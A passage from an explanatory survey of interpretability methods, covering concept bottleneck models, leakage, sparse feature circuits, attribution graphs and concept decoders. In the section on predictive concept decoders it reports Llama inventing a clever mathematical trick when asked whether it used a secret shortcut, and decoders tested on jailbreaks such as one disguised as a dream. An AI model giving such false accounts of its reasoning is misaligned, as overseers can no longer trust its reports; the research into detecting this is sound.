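The penalty sets some weights to zero because it uses their absolute values. Suppose we use least squares to refit the toy bird classifier, whose weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, on data where each concept is independently present half the time. A penalty on absolute weights lowers them all by the same amount, stopping at 0. If that amount is 2, the weights become 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the head uses only the wing stripes and the crest. With a threshold of 3, it agrees with the original on 13 of the 16 combinations of concepts. A penalty on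 squared weights instead multiplies them all by the same fraction. Halving them gives 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so all four concepts stay in use.

To impose an exact limit, Srivastava and colleagues start with a λ so large that hardly any weights survive. They lower it until the number of nonzero weights is close to the target, then remove the smallest weights that exceed it. Their yardstick is the number of effective concepts (NEC):

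NEC = number of nonzero weights in the final layer / number of classes

The NEC is the average number of concepts used per class. If "waxwing" uses two concepts, "shrike" five and "starling" eight, the NEC is 5. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. Models without such a target use many more. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports about 25 to 34 per class for several models on five image collections.

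Showing only a model's top five concepts does not achieve the same thing as training it with a limit. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions changed. For three models trained without a limit, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, which they trained with an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed.

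### Why random words can work

A large set of concepts can give high accuracy even if the concepts are meaningless. Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that image classifiers using enough random words were about as accurate as those using carefully chosen attributes.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the original network's score for a class is 3a + b. We define two concepts, "pizza" as a + b and "Tuesday" as a − b. Since 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b, the head can recover the score exactly from these two concepts, even though neither word is relevant to the class.

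Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. For k random directions in a layer of d neurons, with k no larger than d, the best head has an average squared error of at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

where w lists the original weights for the class and λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The limit falls in a straight line as k grows and reaches zero when there are as many random concepts as neurons.

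Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness by η, the share of the squared weights that a set of directions covers, and usually aim for 0.5. For random directions, the average η is also the factor k/d, so 1,024 random directions in the 2,048 neurons at the end of a ResNet-50 would reach that target on average.

In response, Yan and colleagues developed LM4CV to find small sets of attributes. It learns a few directions in CLIP's embedding space that suit the task, then matches each one to the nearest attribute in a list written by a language model. Every class can use every attribute, so the size of the set is the total number of attributes the network uses.

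When Srivastava and colleagues limited LM4CV to five attributes for the whole network, it identified only 3.6% of the birds in CUB. That limit is much tighter than five concepts per class, which allows up to 1,000 concepts across 200 species. Five yes-or-no attributes have only 32 combinations, too few to tell 200 species apart, although graded scores can carry more information.

Limiting each class to five concepts lowers the accuracy of random concepts, but the size of the drop depends on the task. On ImageNet, a random concept layer reached 41% accuracy, compared with 73% for VLG-CBM. On CUB, it reached 69%, compared with 54% for LF-CBM, an earlier model with concepts from a language model. The encoder in the CUB test had already learned to identify birds, so even random combinations of its activations probably separated many species. Accuracy with five concepts is therefore hard to interpret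 without a random baseline for the same network.

### The cost in accuracy

With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM identified 75.8% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. This seemed to show that using a short list of concepts barely reduces accuracy, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows that VLG-CBM's way of labelling concepts can produce this accuracy by itself.

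VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in photographs of species for which the language model listed that concept. If only waxwing photographs can receive the label "crest", learning to predict "crest" is nearly the same as learning to predict "waxwing". The researchers replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. When they looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

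The same paper proposes a different count, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, a concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The NCC is the average number of concepts, counted from the largest contribution down, needed to reach 95% of the total. This lets a class use more concepts overall than any one image needs. For example, one photograph labelled "pineapple" may show a peeled fruit and another a plant in a field. In a task with three classes, an NEC of 5 would allow at most 15 concepts in the whole network, while an NCC of 5 sets no such limit.

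This table gives the accuracy of each model at an NCC of 5. M-CBM is the paper's own model. DN-CBM is built on CLIP rather than on the original network in the first row.

| Model | 200 bird species | 7 types of skin lesion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, concepts labelled in all images | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
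| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The best model loses three to seven percentage points of accuracy. At an NEC of 5, a measure that counts even tiny weights, M-CBM loses four points on birds, five on ImageNet and ten on skin lesions. Allowing more concepts helps most on lesions. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, M-CBM's accuracy is 75.5% on lesions and 74.2% on birds, so a longer list would make little difference for birds.

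### Bottlenecks built from discovered concepts

M-CBM may lose less accuracy because it takes its concepts from the original network. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in the network's activations, and a language model that can read images names each one and labels about 1,000 photographs for it. The researchers then train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the autoencoder's entries directly, because a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry detects. Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the names and labels. With an open-source model in place of GPT-4.1, accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 fell from 72% to 57%.

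DN-CBM, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Discover-then-Name*, uses the autoencoder's entries as they are. They trained the autoencoder once on CLIP's activations for a general collection of captioned images, named each entry after the nearest of 20,000 common English words in CLIP's space, then trained a sparse final layer for each task. Without a strict limit on the number of concepts, this reduced accuracy very little. On ImageNet, the larger of their two main versions was 79.5% accurate, compared with 80.2% for a classifier that used CLIP's activations directly.

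Rao and colleagues measure conciseness by counting how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the class score, or logit, for each image. They conclude that a small loss of accuracy is enough to get very few concepts per decision. That is hard to reconcile with DN-CBM's 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5, but the two counts treat negative contributions differently. Suppose four concepts contribute 6, 3, 2 and −1, for a score of 10. The first two add up to 9, so two concepts reach 90% of the logit. The NCC ignores signs, so the contributions total 12, and all four are needed to reach 95% of that. The NCC also averages over every class, including those the model rejects.

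A set of concepts that supplies 90% of the logit isn't necessarily sufficient, either. If "waxwing" scores 10 and "shrike" scores 9.5, the concepts that supply 9 of waxwing's points may not be enough to keep its score above shrike's.

A short list is also easier to edit. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. They kept five concepts per class. For water birds these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Because the concepts had names, the researchers could directly identify and remove those that weren't about birds. This raised accuracy on new photographs with mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%. For water birds on land, it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%.

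The concept names can still be misleading. In one of their examples, the concept "plane" was active for a bus station with no plane in sight and contributed to the wrong answer, "airport terminal".

### Short logical rules

Readers given a list of weighted concepts have to combine the weights themselves to work out the network's decision. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, instead train networks from which they can extract rules such as "stripes AND crest".

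Each class has its own small network, which starts by adding up the absolute weights on each concept to get a relevance γ. A softmax turns the relevances into shares that sum to 1:

share of concept j = exp(γ_j / τ) / sum over all concepts l of exp(γ_l / τ)

The network multiplies each concept's score by the ratio of its share to the largest share. Training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ share × log(share). The entropy is highest when all concepts have equal shares and zero when one concept has the whole share, so the penalty pushes the network towards using few concepts.

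With relevances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and τ = 2, dividing each share by the largest gives 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. The rules use only concepts above 0.5, which are the stripes and the crest. With τ = 1, the crest falls to 0.37 and only the stripes remain. The length of the rule therefore depends on τ as well as on the task.

To write the rule, Barbiero and colleagues round each remaining concept to present or absent. Each example the network assigns to the class gives one combination of these, joined with AND. They then join the combinations with OR, adding the most common first, for as long as this improves accuracy on separate examples.

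On four tasks, including identifying bird species and predicting survival in intensive care, these networks were at most 0.15 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary neural network that worked directly on the input data. The rules agreed with the networks' predictions 79% of the time for intensive care and more than 90% for the other tasks, including 99.9% for birds. The bird figure may be less impressive than it looks, because if the test scores each of the 200 species separately, a rule that never applied would agree about 99.5% of the time.

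The rules also changed from one training run to the next. Over five runs on different parts of the bird data, they scored only 36% on a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared. Several short rules may describe the same species about equally well.

### Leakage

A concept's score can carry information about things other than that concept. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes a short list of concepts seem to account for more of the network's behaviour than it does.

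Suppose every bird in a collection has a crest and half of them are waxwings. The encoder gives "crest" a score of 0.95 for waxwings and 0.75 for the others. Every score is above 0.5, so the concept predictions are all correct. But the head can identify every waxwing by checking whether the score is above 0.85. The explanation lists only "crest", even though having a crest doesn't distinguish waxwings from the other birds. Someone who raised a score of 0.75 to 1, to confirm that a bird has a crest, would wrongly change the answer to "waxwing".

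Parisini and colleagues show leakage in a model that must answer yes if either of two concepts is present. With strong supervision of the concepts, the scores for the first concept mostly followed that concept. With weak supervision (λ = 0.01), their distribution looked more like the answer's. They name four main causes of leakage: scores that can hold too much information, missing concepts, a head of the wrong form, and too little supervision.

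Their two measures compare the predicted scores with the true labels:

- Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a concept's score carries about the answer, compared with its true label.
- Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concepts' scores carry about each other, compared with their true labels.

In the crest example, the true label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit, so the concept leaks 1 bit about the answer. Parisini and colleagues found that these measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to corrections. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes another test, which ranks the concepts from least to most related to the answer and checks whether, as more concepts are included, the learned scores predict the answer better than the true labels do.

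A model can have a low leakage score without deciding from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measures of Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of model, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage, while ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its label predictions don't rely on extra information hidden in them.

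All these measures need true concept labels, which automatically discovered concepts lack. The best available check for those concepts is to repeat the training with random words instead. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* did this for M-CBM, real concepts were clearly better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but random words did about as well at 10 or more. Random words were much more accurate than guessing even at the tightest limits, so a small count reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

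### Removing leakage or accepting it

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is the most direct remedy. In the crest example, 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, which removes the hidden information. Parisini and colleagues combine rounding with independent training, so the encoder never learns from the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc version of a more general goal, a representation that keeps all the information about its concept and nothing else. Methods that generate concept labels also benefit from looking for each concept in images of every class.

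However, a strict bottleneck can't make up for a missing concept, such as "scales" in a model that has to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is often necessary for accuracy. The proposed remedy is to train the model so that it also predicts well after someone has corrected all the concepts. Leakage is then "benign", because it fills gaps without making corrections unreliable.

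This is a good argument for models that people will correct, but it doesn't show that a short list is sufficient. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions if some concepts are missing. That seems too strong for a model with rounded scores, because a reader who has the concepts and the weights can calculate its answer exactly, even if the answer is often wrong. Lower accuracy may be acceptable to someone who wants a short and complete explanation.

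### Short reasons without concepts

Networks can also learn to produce short explanations made of input features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) does this with a method called sufficient subset training. The network has a second output that marks the features that make up the explanation. During training, the network processes each input again with the unmarked features replaced. The training loss combines the error in the predicted label, the change in the prediction after the replacement, and the number of marked features. The replacement values can be fixed, random, or chosen to make the prediction change.

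The result resembles an abductive explanation, but the network produces it without a search. Training doesn't guarantee that every marked set is sufficient or minimal. If the replacement values are fixed, checking sufficiency takes only one more run of the network. The marked features are parts of the input, such as pixels, so a person still has to work out whether a patch matters because it shows a crest, a colour or an edge.

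### A new network or an explanation of the old one

The main advantage of a concept bottleneck is that the explanation is part of the computation. If the final layer gives weight to only five concepts, no other concept can affect the score, and we can confirm this without erasing anything or constructing unnatural activations. But this applies only to the last step, and the encoder is as hard to understand as any other network.

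A bottleneck model also can't explain decisions that a different network has already made. M-CBM uses concepts from the original network, but its new concept layer and head can reach different answers. The two networks are 76.7% and 73.7% accurate on birds, so they could agree on anywhere from 50% to 97% of the photographs. An organisation choosing a new system can use the bottleneck model if it accepts the loss of accuracy. Someone who needs to know why an existing system rejected an application or missed a tumour still has to use post-hoc methods.

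## Small sets of features in language models

Most explanations of language models are also post-hoc, but a language model's output is harder to explain than a class label. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. There are tens of thousands of these probabilities, too many to explain at once, so researchers choose one behaviour and express it as a number.

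Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measure its preference between two verbs as

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 after "The teacher", m is −1.8. If it gives "is" 0.05 and "are" 0.5 after "The teachers", m is 2.3. The explanation only has to account for the difference between these two values of m. It doesn't have to explain why the model predicts a verb, because it predicts one in both cases.

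There are also many more candidate concepts. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three sets of activations in each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The autoencoders' dictionaries have nearly 600,000 entries in total, which researchers call features. Dictionaries for larger models have tens of millions. Researchers usually count a feature separately at each position in the text, because a "plural" feature may do one thing at the subject and another just before the verb.

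### Sparse feature circuits

To find the features behind a behaviour, Marks and colleagues estimate how much each one affects m. The direct method is to run the model on "The teacher", set one feature to the value it has for "The teachers", and record the change in m. This takes a separate run for every feature. A faster method estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

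estimated effect = gradient of m with respect to the feature × (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt)

Suppose a "plural subject" feature is 0 for "The teacher" and 3 for "The teachers", and m rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the feature. The estimated effect is then 1.5. This estimate assumes the gradient stays the same as the feature changes. In the earliest layers, the assumption often fails and the estimates are too low, so Marks and colleagues use gradients from ten points between the two values.

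They average the effects over many prompts and keep the features whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. These features and the connections between them form a circuit. The autoencoders fail to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the circuit can also include error nodes. Each error node holds what one autoencoder did not reproduce at one position.

To test a circuit C, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and calculate

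faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the preference of the full model, and m(∅) is the preference when every node has its average value. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.3 and the averaged model 0.5, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. The formula has the same form as Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, with m in place of accuracy.

This ratio can be misleading for a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a prompt for which the ratio differed from the ideal value of 1 by only 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections, but by about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occur when the denominator is close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Marks and colleagues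 mostly avoid this problem by averaging over prompts before dividing.

The complement test reverses the first test by setting the circuit's features to their averages and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the ratio should fall to 0. A circuit can pass the first test but fail this one if the model has another way to detect plural subjects. Marks and colleagues call this test "completeness", using the word in yet another sense.

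They applied both tests to four kinds of sentence, including "The athlete that the managers like", where the noun nearest to the missing verb is plural but the subject is singular. On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few of the circuit's features eliminated the preference, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. The faithfulness scores exclude the earliest layers, which mostly respond to specific words and so may not carry over to new sentences.

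Understanding 100 features would still not give the whole explanation, because some nodes are error nodes that nobody can interpret. Removing the errors from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, severely disrupted the model. A circuit of similar size can also explain much less. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In this circuit, some features detect whether the subject is plural and directly promote a matching verb, while others detect the end of the clause and carry that information there.

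A short list of features can still be useful if people can judge which ones are relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

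### Whether neurons work as well

The comparison with 1,500 neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Each layer of a language model has a block called an MLP that computes thousands of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then mixes them into a shorter list. Marks and colleagues used the mixed outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the numbers before mixing and needed circuits only about a hundredth as large. They suggest that these numbers are better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

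They also changed how they estimate effects. Their method, RelP, replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are accurate for the given prompt, and it uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind CRP's attribution maps. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders did no better on the same model. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, since they are the model's own activations.

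Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits still have too many neurons to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons, then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations altered the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. But the 23 neurons were chosen for being interpretable, and the experiments don't show that they are a sufficient set.

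### Attribution graphs

Sparse feature circuits usually describe a behaviour across many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead explains how a model produces one token after one prompt. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small research model with 18 layers.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at all later layers, so a concept that persists through the network needs only one feature. This makes the explanation shorter, but it can hide steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version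 left out this interaction.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. When the transcoder had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the research model's for half of the test prompts. The research model had completed all the test prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases don't inflate the result.

A match rate of 50% is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and hold the attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The outputs now match exactly, but they would match however poor the transcoder was, as with the remainder in MCD. A more useful measure is how much of the computation passes through the errors.

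To measure this, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between nodes linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The researchers convert the absolute values of these contributions into shares that sum to 1. If A is the table of shares, the influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

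B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In one of their examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from a "say DAG" feature, 20% from an "acronym" feature and 10% from an error. The "say DAG" feature gets 60% of its input from the word "Digital" and 40% from another error, and the "acronym" feature gets all of its input from the word "Group".

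The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. Here it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.62. The completeness score also counts partial explanations, by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is (1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.80. The actual scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", were 0.61 and 0.80.

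An unpruned graph can have millions of connections. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then prunes the connections in a similar way. The table shows the results for a prompt about another invented organisation, with the removed nodes counted as errors.

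| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores are calculated without removing anything from the model, so they can't be compared with those of Yeh and colleagues or Marks and colleagues. They also ignore signs, so if one feature adds 10 to an output and another subtracts 8, both count as influence even though they nearly cancel out. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining nodes would produce the same token.

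Even 55 nodes are a lot to read, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the parts they consider most interesting. These diagrams are the explanations most readers see. The researchers deliberately didn't measure whether the diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

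### What the graphs leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The local replacement model predicted the effects of changes fairly well one layer later, but much less well after many layers. To change an output noticeably, the researchers often had to set features to negative values instead of zero, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

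When a user scrambled the letters in a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but the reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was still about 22% with 30 million features, compared with 11.5% for the research model with 10 million.

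Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph can miss how the model chose its answer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answered "B". The graph linked this answer to features that respond to text following "(B)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year, because the model had selected that option through attention.

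The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so a graph of a confident wrong answer would leave out the suppressed features unless someone thought to include them. Researchers can now look for such failures in other models with the tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which generate attribution graphs for popular models with public weights.

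### Models with fewer connections

If ordinary language models have circuits that are too large to read, researchers can instead train models with smaller ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest, which were most of the model's weights, to zero. This left each neuron connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

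The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search was run for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every node outside it was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth as large as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance, so the circuits also passed the complement test.

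The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Gao and colleagues could describe every step, but they chose their three circuits by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

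Their circuit for closing brackets correctly predicted new errors, which is more convincing than only reproducing outputs the researchers had already seen. In this circuit, the model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

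Greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. Increasing the total number of parameters improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the best models.

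They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that some features correspond in the two models, but not that the ordinary model has an equally small circuit.

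*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights, unlike those of an ordinary model, have individual meanings that people can describe. But the same weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

### Concept lists for another model to read

Another way to get a short explanation is to train a system to produce one. Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce do this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). Their encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts for each token. A second language model, the decoder, receives only these concepts and a question about the first model's behaviour. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

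The encoder and decoder are first trained together on ordinary web text. Llama processes a passage, the encoder turns its activations for 16 tokens into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the next 16 tokens. The decoder is then trained to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. With 16 concepts per token, a full explanation of a 16-token passage can contain up to 256 concepts, so it is longer than the per-token count suggests.

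In one test, Llama had to find a large prime number, and the prompt included the answer as a secret shortcut. When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the shortcut, but it did best when the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave it all the activations. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder had some success only after training on 72 million tokens.

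The bottleneck had mixed effects on tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. For a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the short list of concepts had lost information that was present in the activations.

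People can inspect the concepts behind an answer, but the concepts don't always explain it. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description includes legal contexts was active for 48 of the 50 requests, but the description also includes full stops, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why a model refused.

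The evidence is better for the cause of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so these concepts probably reflect its cause.

The decoder is itself a language model with about eight billion parameters, so it is far from the simple surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja recommend. In one example, it had to infer that Llama was treating the user as male from the relevant concepts, the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person who saw only those names might not reach the same conclusion. More training doesn't seem to solve this, because scores for how well the concepts can be described in words levelled off after about 100 million tokens. When the researchers added a known concept to Llama's activations, an ordinary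 sparse autoencoder found more relevant concepts than their encoder did.

### Whether a circuit holds for other prompts

An explanation of one prompt may not apply to another, even if the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active for all of them, but found none. The features of larger transcoders were even more specialised, so an explanation that is complete for each prompt may be harder to generalise.

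Wu and colleagues tested this more systematically by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts were made by filling different words into several sentence templates. The researchers compared circuits by the intersection over union of their connections. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

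A prediction can have several minimal sets, and a search may find a different one each time, so low overlap doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. But differences between searches wouldn't explain why circuits within each group are so similar. Wu and colleagues also tried to use a circuit from one prompt to promote plural verbs in another, but the model promoted singular verbs instead. They conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways.

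Weight-sparse models didn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that as models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The overlap may have increased only because the models used the same few neurons for many purposes.

Other models and tasks show similar differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that mention two people, repeat one name, and require the model to output the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended mainly on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M it depended on the wording, and in a Gemma model it was sensitive to finer details. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that circuits also vary with the prompt when two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, rate sentences. Renaming labels in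 the prompt, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", reduced the overlap between circuits by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instruction did. In the worst case, the circuits for the original and renamed prompts were about as different as circuits for separate tasks.

Results were more encouraging in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which tested whether a circuit for subject-verb agreement still works when the sentence changes, instead of only comparing components. The circuit recovered 83% of the behaviour for the original template and 81% to 88% for most variations, but failed when the researchers added an adverb before the verb. Marks and colleagues had also found that Pythia-70M used mostly the same features for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like", but fewer of those features for simpler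 sentences.

Whether a model uses the same circuit when a problem's format changes can also help predict when it will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identifies a circuit that models use for arithmetic with numerals, then checks whether it is active when the same problems are written in words. The models almost always got a problem wrong when the circuit was inactive, and sometimes did even when it was active.

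## Do people understand and agree with the chosen concepts?

A short list of concepts can match a network's computation closely and still mean nothing to the person reading it. To find out whether people understand an explanation, researchers have to ask them, and they have asked four different questions:

- Can people name the concept after looking at examples of it?
- Do different people choose the same name?
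- Do people consider the concept relevant to the class?
- Can people use the concept to predict the network's output?

A concept can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose ten photographs of red berries on twigs illustrate the toy bird classifier's concept for berries. One viewer might call it "berries", another "red" and a third "twigs", so all three can name the concept but they don't agree on what it is. Viewers would probably agree about a concept whose examples all show snow, but a birdwatcher would find snow irrelevant to whether a bird is a waxwing. The grey belly passes the first three tests, since it is easy to recognise and a field guide mentions it. But knowing about it hardly helps to predict the network's output, because someone who ignored it would be wrong for only one of the sixteen combinations of features.

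Passing the last test also doesn't imply passing the others. The toy direction with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 predicts every output, but nobody could name it.

Most studies cover only one or two of these questions. In Yeh and colleagues' study, 20 people named concepts by picking out shapes in synthetic images. Canizales and colleagues used a language model to judge relevance by labelling words.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) observed a gap between the concepts doctors treated as relevant and those that affected a model's predictions. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions with help from a concept bottleneck model that had 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could use sliders to change the model's concept scores.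 They made 93 changes, 44 of which switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Some of the doctors were only exploring, but many of the concepts they adjusted seem to have had little weight in the model.

### Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

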